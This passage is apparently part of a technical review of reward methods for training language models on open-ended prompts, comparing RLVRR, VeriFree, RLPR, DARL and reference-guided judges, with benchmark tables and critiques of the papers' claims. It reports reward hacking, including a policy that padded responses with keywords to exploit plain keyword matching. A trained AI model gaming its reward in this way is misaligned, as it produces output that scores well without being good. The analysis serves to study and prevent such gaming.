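- a rubric judge, for which GPT-4o-mini decided whether a response met each item on a checklist
- RLPR, which, as the open-source group OpenBMB describes it, uses the average probability of the reference answer as the reward

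They also fine-tuned the models on GPT-4o-mini's answers, once with the 10,000 prompts used for reinforcement learning and once with all 100,000. The table gives the average over AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench, IFEval and FollowBench. Each figure is also averaged over three runs.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 9.6 | 11.6 | 40.9 |
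| Random reward | 11.0 | 12.6 | 12.7 |
| BLEU | 23.8 | 31.6 | 39.4 |
| RLPR | 27.5 | 36.7 | 43.3 |
| Rubric judge | 28.3 | 37.2 | 43.5 |
| Scalar reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 | 44.3 |
| Fine-tuning, 10,000 answers | 26.7 | 36.3 | 43.1 |
| Fine-tuning, 100,000 answers | 30.5 | 38.5 | 44.8 |
| RLVRR | 31.1 | 39.8 | 46.3 |

RLVRR performed best on all three models. Using BLEU as the reward worked less well than plain fine-tuning on the same prompts, and it made the Llama policy slightly worse. The scalar reward model was also a stronger baseline than the older ones in Chang and colleagues' experiment.

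Random rewards barely changed the Qwen models' scores but lowered Llama's from 40.9 to 12.7. Random rewards push a policy in no consistent direction, so the drop suggests that something else in the Llama training could damage the model. Jiang and colleagues do not explain it.

A developer who starts from a finished chat model would see smaller gains than those on the Qwen models. Jiang and colleagues also trained the chat versions of both models, and RLVRR raised the average from 29.3 to 36.4 for the smaller and from 41.0 to 46.4 for the larger. Training with the scalar reward model raised the averages to 33.7 and 44.5, and DPO, with GPT-4o-mini choosing the better and worse responses, raised them to 33.1 and 44.0.

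### Where the lead over the reward model comes from

The gap between the RLVRR policy and the reward-model policy varies across the five benchmarks, which the average does not show. This table gives the RLVRR policy's score minus the reward-model policy's score on each benchmark. The last column gives the share of the total lead that comes from IFEval and FollowBench, the two benchmarks that test whether a model obeys constraints in the prompt.

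| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench | IFEval | FollowBench | Share from the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, base | +1.3 | +1.6 | +0.3 | +4.9 | +3.6 | 73% |
| Qwen 3B, chat | +2.0 | +2.4 | +0.3 | +6.0 | +2.6 | 65% |
| Qwen 7B, base | +0.8 | +1.4 | +0.1 | +4.6 | +5.6 | 82% |
| Qwen 7B, chat | +3.8 | +2.2 | +0.4 | +1.2 | +1.8 | 32% |
| Llama 8B, chat | +4.2 | +1.6 | 0.0 | +1.7 | +2.5 | 42% |

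In three of the four Qwen comparisons, most of the lead comes from obeying constraints. On AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, where a judge decides which of two answers is better overall, the two Qwen base models gained only 0.8 to 1.6 points more from RLVRR than from the reward model. MT-Bench barely affects these averages because Jiang and colleagues average its 10-point scores with percentages. Multiplying its scores by ten would somewhat lower the share of the lead that comes from obeying constraints, but that share would stay above half in the same three comparisons.

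The lead on IFEval is good evidence that the improvement is real, since that benchmark uses no judge. An obvious explanation would be the style checks, because many of IFEval's instructions concern length and format. But when Jiang and colleagues switched off one half of the reward at a time on the 3-billion-parameter base model, the results pointed elsewhere:

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench | IFEval | FollowBench | Average |
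|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content and style | 23.7 | 35.3 | 7.6 | 37.7 | 51.2 | 31.1 |
| Content only | 19.6 | 28.5 | 6.6 | 36.6 | 50.1 | 28.3 |
| Style only | 9.6 | 10.2 | 6.7 | 28.6 | 35.5 | 18.1 |
| Scalar reward model | 22.4 | 33.7 | 7.3 | 32.8 | 47.6 | 28.8 |

Removing the style checks lowered the scores on IFEval and FollowBench by only 1.1 points each, and rewarding the keywords alone still beat the reward model on both. This is probably because GPT-4o-mini's references mostly satisfy the constraints in their prompts, so an answer that violates a constraint will also miss some of the keywords. A reward model, by contrast, can score a fluent answer too highly even when it leaves something out.

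On AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, by contrast, the policy trained on keywords alone scored 2.8 and 5.2 points below the reward-model policy, and adding the style checks produced small leads instead. These checks reward the policy for presenting its answers the way GPT-4o-mini does, and the benchmark judge came from the same developer. Readers may like that presentation too, but Jiang and colleagues did not have people compare the answers, so the part of the lead that depends on style is less certain than the lead on IFEval.

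### Fine-tuning on ten times as much data

Jiang and colleagues claim in the abstract of their conference paper that RLVRR "substantially outperforms" fine-tuning on ten times more data. But its average score is only 0.6 points higher on one Qwen base model (31.1 against 30.5), 1.3 points higher on the other (39.8 against 38.5), and 1.5 points higher on Llama. The Llama result also contradicts a statement in the paper's appendix that RLVRR beat every baseline on that model by more than 2 points.

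A lead of 0.6 points is too small to call substantial. IFEval has 541 prompts, so a single score of about 38% has a sampling error of roughly two points, although the error is smaller when two models are compared on the same prompts. The smaller RLVRR policy also trailed the model fine-tuned on 100,000 answers on one of the five benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 (23.7 against 25.1), and tied with it on FollowBench. "Matches or slightly exceeds" would describe the base-model results better.

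RLVRR compares better with fine-tuning when both use the same prompts. With 10,000 prompts, it beat fine-tuning by 4.4 points on the smaller Qwen model, 3.5 on the larger one and 3.2 on Llama. RLVRR had three references for each prompt, but this explains little of the difference. With a single reference, the smaller Qwen model still averaged 30.7, compared with 26.7 for fine-tuning. A developer who already has references could therefore train a better model by extracting checks from them than by fine-tuning on them, an advantage that was not clear for BLEU.

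RLVRR also preserved the models' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, better than fine-tuning on 100,000 answers did. Fine-tuning lowered the smaller Qwen model's score from 66.8 to 60.4, the larger one's from 74.2 to 70.9, and Llama's from 69.4 to 65.4. After RLVRR, all three scored slightly higher than before training. This is a better argument for the method than its narrow lead on open-ended prompts.

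Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to memorization. They measured how close each model's answers came to the references on 1,000 prompts from the training set and 1,000 new ones. The fine-tuned model's answers shared more wording with the references on the training prompts, but RLVRR's shared more on the new ones. Similarity in meaning, measured by a network that turns each text into a vector, followed the same pattern with smaller gaps. It was 0.85 for fine-tuning and 0.84 for RLVRR on the training prompts, and 0.76 and 0.78 on the new ones. Both models did worse on new prompts, so RLVRR reduced memorization but didn't eliminate it.

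A further experiment suggests that a model learns better from text close to its own. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned a fresh copy of the smaller base model on the finished RLVRR policy's answers to the 10,000 prompts. This copy averaged 29.2, 2.5 points more than a copy fine-tuned on GPT-4o-mini's answers, even though GPT-4o-mini is the stronger writer. A third copy, trained on answers from a fine-tuned model, averaged only 25.0.

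The quality of the references still matters. When Llama3-70B-Instruct replaced GPT-4o-mini as the writer of both the references and the checks, the smaller RLVRR policy averaged 28.9. That is again 0.6 points more than fine-tuning on ten times as many answers from the same source, but about the same as the scalar reward model's 28.8. So the lead over the reward model on this policy depended on having references from GPT-4o-mini. Llama's references may have been worse, or they may have matched the OpenAI judge's preferences less closely.

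### Padding with keywords

The longest common subsequence proved essential. When Jiang and colleagues replaced it with the share of keywords that appear anywhere in the response, the smaller Qwen policy's average fell from 31.1 to 17.8.

| Change to RLVRR | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 31.1 |
| One reference instead of three | 30.7 |
| Keywords extracted in one step, without key points | 30.2 |
| Equal weights for all style checks | 29.9 |
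| Keywords chosen by word statistics, 15% of the words | 27.4 |
| Keywords chosen by word statistics, 30% of the words | 27.2 |
| Keywords chosen at random, 15% of the words | 27.0 |
| Plain keyword matching instead of the subsequence score | 17.8 |

In the sky example, plain matching is fairer to the correct paraphrase, giving it 1 instead of 0.5 because word order no longer matters. But it also gives 1 to the list repeated three times, and it never penalizes a policy for adding more text. Without access to the keywords the program will look for, a policy can raise its expected score by mentioning everything that might be relevant. The policy in this experiment did so, and its responses became extremely wordy.

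The resulting model was slightly worse than one trained on the style checks alone, which averaged 18.1. The keyword reward was therefore useless or even harmful, although the same keywords worked well with the subsequence score. The style checks usually include one on length, but they did not prevent this. They make up half of the reward, and length is only one of several checks, so a policy can fail the length check and still earn a higher total reward if the extra text includes enough keywords.

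Jiang and colleagues attribute the collapse to both the loss of keyword order and the incentive to write more. Their experiment changed both at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. The denominator probably mattered more than the order. If the program still required the right order but divided only by the length of the reference's sequence, the list repeated three times would again score 4/4, and padding would not lower the score.

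This protection also penalizes legitimate repetition, because any repetition lengthens the response's sequence. The answer "Air molecules scatter blue light more than red light, so blue light reaches us from all over the sky" is correct and explains more than the reference does. But it mentions "blue light" twice, so it has five matches and scores 4/5, less than the false Response B. A good explanation that repeats its main term in every paragraph could lose more, unless the reference repeats the term as often.

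Changing how the keywords were selected had a less dramatic effect. Random words, excluding common ones such as "the" and "of", still gave an average of 27.0, higher than fine-tuning on the same prompts. Choosing words by TF-IDF, a formula that favors words frequent in one text but rare in others, was hardly better, and doubling the number of words did not help. Having GPT-4o-mini select the words added about four points. Most of the improvement over the untrained model therefore did not depend on judging which words matter, perhaps because on most prompts a response that covers the topic properly will contain more of almost any set of words from the reference.

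### Length and variety

Jiang and colleagues also tracked response length during training. With RLVRR, responses grew quickly at first, then shortened and leveled off, whereas with the scalar reward model they kept growing. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that RLVRR is robust against reward hacking.

The stable response length shows that the policy was not exploiting length. But RLVRR rewards responses for being about as long as the reference and penalizes surplus keywords, so we would expect stable length whether or not the policy had found some other weakness. A policy that wrote fluent, false answers with the right keywords would produce the same length curve. Detecting this would have required a separate measure of quality during training, like the gold scores in earlier experiments.

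The run was also short, which is another limitation. The style score stopped rising after about 60 steps, while the content score was still rising slowly. The policies in the reasoning-judge experiment wrote almost nine times as many responses before their gold scores rose sharply.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether rewarding similarity to a reference makes a policy's answers alike. They sampled five answers to each benchmark prompt and computed *Self-BLEU*, which measures how much wording the answers share, so a lower score means more variety. The RLVRR policy scored 24.0, the reward-model policy 23.9, and the developers' chat version 23.7. These scores are practically equal, which supports the claim that RLVRR does not reduce variety. Jiang and colleagues also say that RLVRR increases variety compared with other rewards, but the reward-model policy's score is no worse.

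In the same test, the best of the five answers scored 33.2 on average for RLVRR and 30.8 for the reward model. The gap is about as large as in the main results, so the RLVRR policy did not gain its lead by sacrificing the occasional excellent answer. However, Self-BLEU compares only answers to the same prompt, so it would miss repetition across prompts, such as the repeated openings in the short-story and BLEU experiments.

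### Training on mathematics at the same time

Because RLVRR produces a score between 0 and 1 without loading a second model, it is easy to combine with a final-answer verifier in the same training run. Jiang and colleagues tested this combination on the smaller Qwen base model, using competition problems from the MATH dataset. Every run used 10,000 prompts in total, and they measured the average score on six mathematics benchmarks and on the five open-ended ones.

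| Training prompts and reward | Mathematics | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 46.1 | 9.6 |
| Mathematics with the verifier | 51.9 | 22.6 |
| Mathematics with RLVRR | 51.1 | 25.3 |
| Open-ended with RLVRR | 49.8 | 31.1 |
| Half mathematics with the verifier, half open-ended with RLVRR | 51.9 | 30.7 |
| Half mathematics with the verifier, half open-ended with the scalar reward model | 50.4 | 28.2 |
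| Developers' own chat version | 51.4 | 29.3 |

The mixed run matched the mathematics-only run on mathematics and came within 0.4 points of the open-ended run on open-ended prompts, with half as many prompts of each kind. It also scored slightly higher on both averages than the chat version that Qwen's developers trained on far more data. Those averages make the mixed run look a little better than it is, because the chat version is much better at following exact instructions. The chat version scored 54.9 on IFEval, against 37.7 for the policy that RLVRR trained on open-ended prompts alone.

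RLVRR came close to the verifier even on the mathematics problems, where it compared the keywords of a worked solution and did not check the final answer. For a base model that already solves many of these problems, rewarding resemblance to a good solution may work nearly as well as rewarding correctness. It might help a stronger model less, because that model's mistakes are harder to spot from the wording.

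In the mathematics-only run, training with a verifier raised the open-ended average from 9.6 to 22.6, which is 60% of the gain that RLVRR achieved with open-ended prompts. Much of the open-ended improvement thus has little to do with the reward for open-ended text. A base model often fails to answer or keeps writing after the answer, and any reward that discourages this will produce a large jump. Differences between rewards are therefore easier to interpret than each reward's gain over the base model.

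Replacing RLVRR with the scalar reward model in the mixed run lowered the open-ended average by 2.5 points, about the same gap as without the mathematics. It also lowered the mathematics average by 1.5 points. More than half of that drop came from one benchmark, Minerva Math, where the score was 24.7 with the reward model and 29.4 with RLVRR, so the drop is weak evidence that a reward model interferes with learning mathematics.

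## Letting a model compare the response with the reference answer

A keyword check can give full marks to a false sentence because it does not interpret the sentence. A language model can interpret it, and researchers have used one in two ways to compare a response with a reference answer. The first is to measure the probability the policy assigns to the reference after generating its own reasoning, so training needs no second model. The second is to give the response and the reference to a language model acting as judge.

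Probability rewards work well on questions whose answers are a few words long, but there is little evidence on long answers. Judges with a reference are better supported by evidence on open-ended prompts. In one experiment, policies trained with them were about as good as those trained with a scalar reward model.

### The probability of the reference answer

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, propose a method called VeriFree for policies that first write out their reasoning $s$ and then an answer $a$. A final-answer verifier would compare $a$ with the reference $a^*$ and return 1 or 0. VeriFree instead discards the policy's answer, puts the reference in its place and uses the probability of the reference as the reward:

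$$r(x,s) = \pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,s)$$

This takes a single pass through the network, because the text to be scored already exists.

The formula follows from the verifier's reward if only one string counts as correct. The expected reward is then

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid x,s)\,\mathbb{1}\{a=a^*\}\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,s)\big]$$

The sum runs over every answer the policy could write, but only the term for $a^*$ is nonzero. VeriFree therefore maximizes the same quantity as training with a verifier, but computes the average over answers exactly instead of estimating it from one sampled answer. If a given piece of reasoning leads to the right answer 30% of the time, the verifier returns 1 for about three in ten sampled answers and 0 for the rest. VeriFree returns 0.3 every time, which makes the updates less noisy.

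The gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,s)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(s\mid x)+\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,s)\big)\Big]$$

The first part makes reasoning more probable if it leads to the reference. The second trains the policy to write the reference after that reasoning, much like supervised fine-tuning, but with a weight equal to the reference's probability. Zhou and colleagues illustrate the effect of this weight with reasoning that ends with 7 apples when the correct answer is 6. Two earlier methods would train the policy at full weight to write "6" after that reasoning, while VeriFree gives this training little weight because "6" has a low probability there.

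Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects, all with reference answers of fewer than seven tokens. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU multiple-choice test, rose from 59.8 to 67.2. When a small trained verifier provided the reward instead, the score reached 65.9. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the two methods scored almost the same, at 46.9 and 47.0.

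The assumption of a single correct string is a more serious limitation for open-ended text than for these questions. When Zhou and colleagues added equivalent forms of the correct answer to a set of mathematics problems, results improved only slightly. But a good explanation can be written in far more ways than a number can.

### Why the probability of a long answer is close to zero

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks with every token. The table compares two pieces of reasoning. The policy gives each token of the reference a probability of 0.80 after the first and 0.81 after the second.

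| Probability of each token | Whole answer of 6 tokens | Whole answer of 200 tokens | Mean over tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.26 | 4 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.80 |
| 0.81 | 0.28 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.81 |

The product is a usable reward with six tokens, but with 200 it is so small that VeriFree's update practically vanishes. VeriFree subtracts the average reward of the other responses from each reward but does not divide by the standard deviation, which would restore the scale.

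Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as GRPO does, could restore it, but an increase from 0.80 to 0.81 makes the long answer's probability twelve times as high. One response in each group would usually score far higher than the rest, and the update would treat the rest as almost equally bad.

RLPR, the method that Jiang and colleagues included among their baselines, uses the mean probability per token instead. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, define the score as

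$$r(x,s) = \frac{1}{|a^*|}\sum_{t}\pi_\theta(a^*_t\mid x,s,a^*_{<t})$$

where $a^*_t$ is token $t$ of the reference and $a^*_{<t}$ is everything before it. They give the example of two three-token answers with probabilities of 0.01, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.05, 0.7, 0.9. The products differ by a factor of five, while the means are 0.54 and 0.55. An unexpected synonym in the reference can therefore ruin the product but does little to the mean.

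This was by far the most important part of the method. When Yu and colleagues used the whole answer's probability instead, the policy's score fell from 55.4 to 33.5 on TheoremQA, a set of science questions that require theorems, and from 56.5 to 34.2 on Minerva Math.

### Two further steps in RLPR

Some reference answers are easy to guess. "No" may have a probability of 0.5 before the policy has reasoned at all. RLPR therefore computes the same score without the reasoning, $r_0(x)$, and rewards only the improvement:

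$$\hat r(x,s) = \operatorname{clip}\big(r(x,s)-r_0(x),\,0,\,1\big)$$

With GRPO, most of this correction should cancel, because all responses to a prompt share the same $r_0$. The clipping does not cancel, because it gives a reward of zero to every response whose reasoning made the reference less probable, and the update no longer distinguishes between them. Leaving the correction out lowered the two scores by 2.7 and 2.4 points.

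The second step drops prompts on which the rewards barely vary, because GRPO tends to magnify trivial differences. RLPR discards a group if the standard deviation of its rewards is below a threshold that follows a moving average during training. Without this filter, the scores were 2.9 and 1.4 points lower.

Yu and colleagues used RLPR to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on 77,000 questions outside mathematics. The model's average over seven benchmarks rose from 40.9 to 53.6, compared with 52.6 for a rule-based verifier and 49.4 for their own run of VeriFree. RLPR also scored higher than the rule-based verifier on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model (42.3 against 38.5) and on a small Gemma model (26.0 against 25.3).

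They also checked the reward against human labels of correctness, using 50 general and 50 mathematical questions with several responses each. On the general questions, the rule-based verifier ranked a correct response above an incorrect one only 61% of the time (chance is 50%), mostly because it rejected correct answers in unfamiliar wording. The mean token probability did clearly better, even when computed by a 0.5-billion-parameter model, and was almost uncorrelated with response length.

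### What averaging over tokens hides

The mean token probability can be computed for a reference answer of any length, but it becomes less informative as the answer grows. If poor reasoning lowers the probability of the one decisive token in a date from 0.9 to 0.1, the mean over a 200-token reference falls by only 0.004.

Many of the other tokens will have similar probabilities whatever the policy's reasoning, because the formula also conditions on the preceding words of the reference. In "Air molecules scatter blue light more than red light", the last word is almost certain given the words before it. As the reference gets longer, its earlier words help more to predict the later ones, so the score depends less on the reasoning.

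RLPR also never scores the answer the policy wrote. The reward depends on the reasoning and the reference, but the update reinforces the whole response. A policy that reasons correctly about scattering and then writes Response B, with its false "do not", gets the same reward as if it had written the reference. This seldom matters for short answers, since the reasoning usually determines them. But in open-ended writing, much of the quality depends on how the answer is worded and organized, which this reward doesn't measure.

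### Scoring the policy's own answer

The *conditional expectation reward*, which Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026) introduce in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, brings the policy's answer back into the calculation. The policy writes a group of responses with reasoning $s_1,\dots,s_M$. The reward for an answer $a$ is the average probability of the reference after these pieces of reasoning, with more weight on those that make $a$ probable:

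$$r(a) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{M}\pi_\theta(a\mid x,s_j)\,\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,s_j)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M}\pi_\theta(a\mid x,s_j)}$$

An answer therefore scores well if the reasoning that leads to it would also lead to the reference. Take the question "Is quantum physics deterministic?", which Xiao and colleagues use, with "No" as the reference. The probabilities in this table are made up:

| Answer | Probability after reasoning 1 | Probability after reasoning 2 | Reward |
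|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (the reference) | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| "It is not deterministic" | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| "Yes" | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

The paraphrase receives about as much reward as the reference, although they share no words. Xiao and colleagues prove that the average reward over all of a policy's possible answers equals the probability of an exact match, which VeriFree also maximizes. The new reward distributes the credit differently, giving some to correct answers that are worded differently from the reference.

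Wrong answers can also earn some reward. In an example from Xiao and colleagues' training run, the question was how many positive multiples of 7 below 1,000 end in 3. The correct answer, 14, earned 0.752, while 13 earned 0.313 and 94 earned almost nothing. They attribute the partial credit for 13 to its closeness to 14, but the formula doesn't measure numerical distance. A likelier explanation is that similar reasoning led to both answers, perhaps because the policy sometimes miscounted by one.

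The gains were modest. After training on general questions, the policies had these averages over six benchmarks:

| Reward | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| VeriFree | 44.9 | 48.4 |
| Exact match | 46.5 | 49.5 |
| Rule-based verifier | 47.6 | 51.7 |
| Trained verifier model | 47.7 | 51.8 |
| Conditional expectation reward | 48.7 | 52.3 |
| Average of rule-based and conditional expectation rewards | 49.0 | 52.5 |

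VeriFree did worse than exact match here, although the two have the same expected reward and VeriFree's reward is less noisy. This contradicts the impression its own paper gives, where VeriFree did about as well as a trained verifier.

All six benchmarks use mathematics problems or multiple-choice questions, and the formula suggests the new reward would lose its advantage on long answers. A 200-token answer is usually far more probable after the reasoning that produced it than after any other. That reasoning therefore gets nearly all the weight, and $r(a)$ shrinks to VeriFree's reward, which is practically zero for a long reference.

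### A small bonus for different wording

Rewarding the probability of one reference may also make a policy cling to its wording. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DARL*, add a bonus for answers that differ moderately from the reference. They compute RLPR's mean token probability twice, once for the reference and once for the policy's own answer, and take the difference:

$$\Delta = \max\big(r(a^*)-r(a),\,0\big)$$

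$$r_{\text{DARL}} = \begin{cases}0.99\,r(a^*) + 0.01\,\Delta & \text{if } \Delta \le r(a^*)/10\\ 0.99\,r(a^*) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the reference has a mean probability of 0.80 and the policy's answer has 0.75, the difference of 0.05 is within the limit of 0.08, so the answer earns a bonus of 0.0005. The bonus is at most a thousandth of $r(a^*)$, so with GRPO it matters only when the responses in a group are otherwise nearly tied.

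For such a small change, the reported effect is surprisingly large. On seven benchmarks of logic, code and writing, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy averaged 46.5 with DARL and 37.0 with RLPR. An ablation suggests that much of the gap has another cause:

| Training | Logic puzzles (AutoLogic, English) | Code (HumanEval+) | Writing (WritingBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLPR | 31.9 | 59.1 | 67.5 |
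| DARL with the bonus set to zero | 42.4 | 67.7 | 67.5 |
| DARL | 43.9 | 73.2 | 70.9 |

Without the bonus, DARL should be nearly the same as RLPR, but it scored 10.5 points higher on logic puzzles and 8.6 points higher on code. Huang and colleagues do not explain this. Writing is the only task where the whole gain, 3.4 points, appeared when the bonus was added.

### Tests on long text

WritingBench is the most relevant of these benchmarks because it asks for long pieces of writing, which a 7-billion-parameter critic model grades. All three probability rewards raised the untrained Qwen model's score considerably from 38.3, with VeriFree reaching 69.5. The developers' own chat version scored 80.7.

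However, the training prompts were reasoning questions, so these scores show that practice on such questions carries over to writing, but not that the reward can assess a long text. As with the mathematics-only run in the RLVRR experiment, part of the improvement may come from a base model learning to answer the prompt and stop.

The results for Llama are harder to interpret because the starting score may be a copying error. Huang and colleagues give writing scores of 66.3 before training, 53.5 after RLPR and 71.6 after DARL. But five of the seven scores listed for the untrained Llama model, including the 66.3, are identical to those of a different model. If the 66.3 is correct, RLPR made the model's writing worse.

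Jiang and colleagues' comparison is a more direct test, because their references were full answers to open-ended prompts. RLPR's average score was 0.6 to 1.3 points lower than the scalar reward model's on all three policies. A probability reward can evidently work with longer references, but this experiment gives no reason to prefer it.

### Judges that read the reference

A judge model that compares the response with the reference scores the text the policy actually wrote and can accept wording that the reference does not use. Su and colleagues, in *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025), applied this to free-form answers in medicine, chemistry, psychology, economics and education. They found that different language models largely agreed on whether an answer was correct when they had an expert's reference answer, and that a 7-billion-parameter model could learn to give these verdicts as a reward.

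The questions in that work have a correct answer, even if it can take many forms. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* introduces PrefBERT, which is meant for answers of several sentences or paragraphs. PrefBERT is a small network, trained on answers with quality ratings, that reads the response and the reference and returns a score. It can use facts in the reference, but it scores the text in one pass, like a scalar reward model.

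### How much a reference helps a judge

*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on larger judges. The researchers asked 11 open models of 7 to 72 billion parameters to choose the better of two answers, and compared the choices with human labels on 1,385 pairs from five datasets. GPT-4o wrote the reference answers, and every judge saw each pair in both orders.

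Adding a reference to an existing prompt raised the judges' average accuracy only from 72.3% to 74.0%. Instructions for using the reference helped more. The best prompt, RefEval, tells the judge to check facts against the reference, compare how closely each answer matches it, and disfavor content that goes beyond it. It reached 79.1%. A prompt that only asked which answer was more similar to the reference reached 77.7%.

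Shi and colleagues emphasize a gain of 6.8 points, from 72.3% to 79.1%, but part of it comes from better instructions. Their prompt without a reference reached 73.7%, which leaves 5.4 points for the reference and the instructions on using it. Their figures for the individual judges imply a smaller gain of 4.2 points, from 75.8% to 80.0%, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

Weak judges benefited most:

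| Judge | Basic prompt | Improved prompt, no reference | RefEval, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 47.0 | 61.2 | 69.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.1 | 72.3 | 77.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.0 | 71.8 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 81.5 | 83.3 | 82.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 79.4 | 83.4 | 84.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.9 |
| GPT-4o, with its own references | 86.9 | 86.8 | 87.6 |

Shi and colleagues claim a significant improvement for every open judge, but the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model did slightly worse with a reference, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's gain of 0.3 points over the improved prompt was not significant. A reference adds little when the judge is strong enough to generate a nearly equivalent answer itself.

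The quality of the reference also matters more for a strong judge. On four of the datasets, the 70-billion-parameter Llama judge scored 83.2% without a reference, 83.4% with one from a 7-billion-parameter model and 85.6% with one from GPT-4o. Even the weak model's references raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge by two points.

References helped especially on a dataset where the worse answer was deliberately made to look appealing, for instance with an engaging tone or better formatting. Average accuracy there rose from 67.8% with the improved prompt to 74.9% with RefEval. This is encouraging for training, because a policy being optimized also tends to produce answers that look better than they are.

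Shi and colleagues also tested whether better references help the strongest judges. One of them revised GPT-4o's references for 23 of the 319 pairs in this dataset, without seeing the answers being compared, and GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 86.8% to 88.4%. But the researchers had picked the 23 pairs from those GPT-4o had judged wrongly, so its accuracy on them could hardly fall. The other three judges they tested also gained just under two points. Repairing references can therefore correct known mistakes, but we can't tell from this small sample how much human editing would help on an ordinary set of prompts.

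Most of these results concern choices between two answers, but a reference also helped when the 11 judges graded each answer separately on a scale of 1 to 5, raising their accuracy from 67.8% to 73.6%. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, their average accuracy rose from 80.0% to 81.7%.

### Training a policy with its own reference-guided verdicts

Shi and colleagues then used the judges for training, on 60,000 prompts with reference answers from DeepSeek-V3. The training had two stages:

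1. They fine-tuned the policy on the reference answers.
2. The fine-tuned policy wrote five responses to each prompt. A copy of the same model acted as the judge and compared all ten pairs of responses with the reference at hand. The best and the worst response then formed a preference pair for DPO.

For comparison, they replaced the judge in the second stage with the same model without references, with two measures of similarity to the reference (ROUGE and BERTScore), and with ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter scalar reward model from 2024. Each cell gives the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate and then the Arena-Hard score:

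| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 25.0 / 27.1 | 14.4 / 23.4 |
| DPO with ArmoRM, no fine-tuning on references | 49.2 / 40.4 | 32.6 / 58.6 |
| Fine-tuning on references | 53.9 / 42.2 | 48.8 / 56.5 |
| … then DPO with ROUGE | 56.4 / 52.1 | 50.9 / 67.4 |
| … then DPO with BERTScore | 58.8 / 53.0 | 55.3 / 64.5 |
| … then DPO with the judge, no reference | 67.5 / 53.8 | 65.1 / 71.8 |
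| … then DPO with ArmoRM | 73.9 / 58.6 | 66.8 / 72.2 |
| … then DPO with the judge and reference | 73.1 / 58.7 | 70.0 / 74.1 |

Fine-tuning on the references alone produced much of the improvement and beat DPO with ArmoRM in three of the four comparisons. A developer with good references should therefore probably start by fine-tuning on them. But the second stage added 16.5 to 21.2 points, so the references were still useful after the policy had learned to imitate them.

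The comparison with the reference-free judge is the cleanest, because both judges are the same fine-tuned model and differ only in their prompts and access to the reference. The reference added 5.6 and 4.9 points on AlpacaEval and 4.9 and 2.3 on Arena-Hard. The 2.3-point gain is within the benchmark's margin of error of about two points either way. The gain was largest on code and mathematics prompts. On creative prompts, it was also considerable for Llama but small for Qwen. These results fit the idea that a reference helps most when facts or correct steps decide which answer is better.

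The reference-guided judge also performed about as well as ArmoRM, without any human preference data of its own. On AlpacaEval, it was slightly behind ArmoRM with Llama and 3.2 points ahead with Qwen, and on Arena-Hard the differences were within the margin of error. However, ArmoRM is older than Skywork-Reward-V2, the model RLVRR was compared with, so this does not show that a 7- or 8-billion-parameter judge with references can match the best scalar reward models.

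The two similarity measures used the same references but still did worse than a judge that used none. On AlpacaEval, DPO with ROUGE improved on fine-tuning by 2.1 to 2.5 points, compared with 13.6 to 16.3 for DPO with the reference-free judge. When a policy already imitates the references, more overlap with them seems to be a poor way to tell which of its answers is better.

When GPT-4o-mini wrote the references instead, the final Llama policy scored 44.4 on AlpacaEval and 58.3 on Arena-Hard. Training with the reference-guided judge still gave better results than training with the reference-free one, by 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 16.6 on Arena-Hard. The Arena-Hard gap is probably a poor estimate of the value of a reference, because the reference-free judge improved that score by only 1.0 point in this run, compared with 11.6 in the run with DeepSeek-V3's references.

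These results provide little evidence about reward hacking. The policy wrote all its responses before DPO began, so it could not find a weakness in the judge and get repeated rewards for exploiting it, the way the policies in the reasoning-judge experiment did.

### What a reference leaves to the judge

A reference can supply facts that the judge lacks. Even a judge without the explanation for the sky's color can detect that "do not scatter" in Response B contradicts "scatter" in the reference. The reference also gives different judges a common standard. In Shi and colleagues' tests, adding a reference raised the average agreement between two judges from 76.6% to 81.4%. Some of that agreement may come from accepting the reference's mistakes, because a judge told that the reference is correct is unlikely to reject them.

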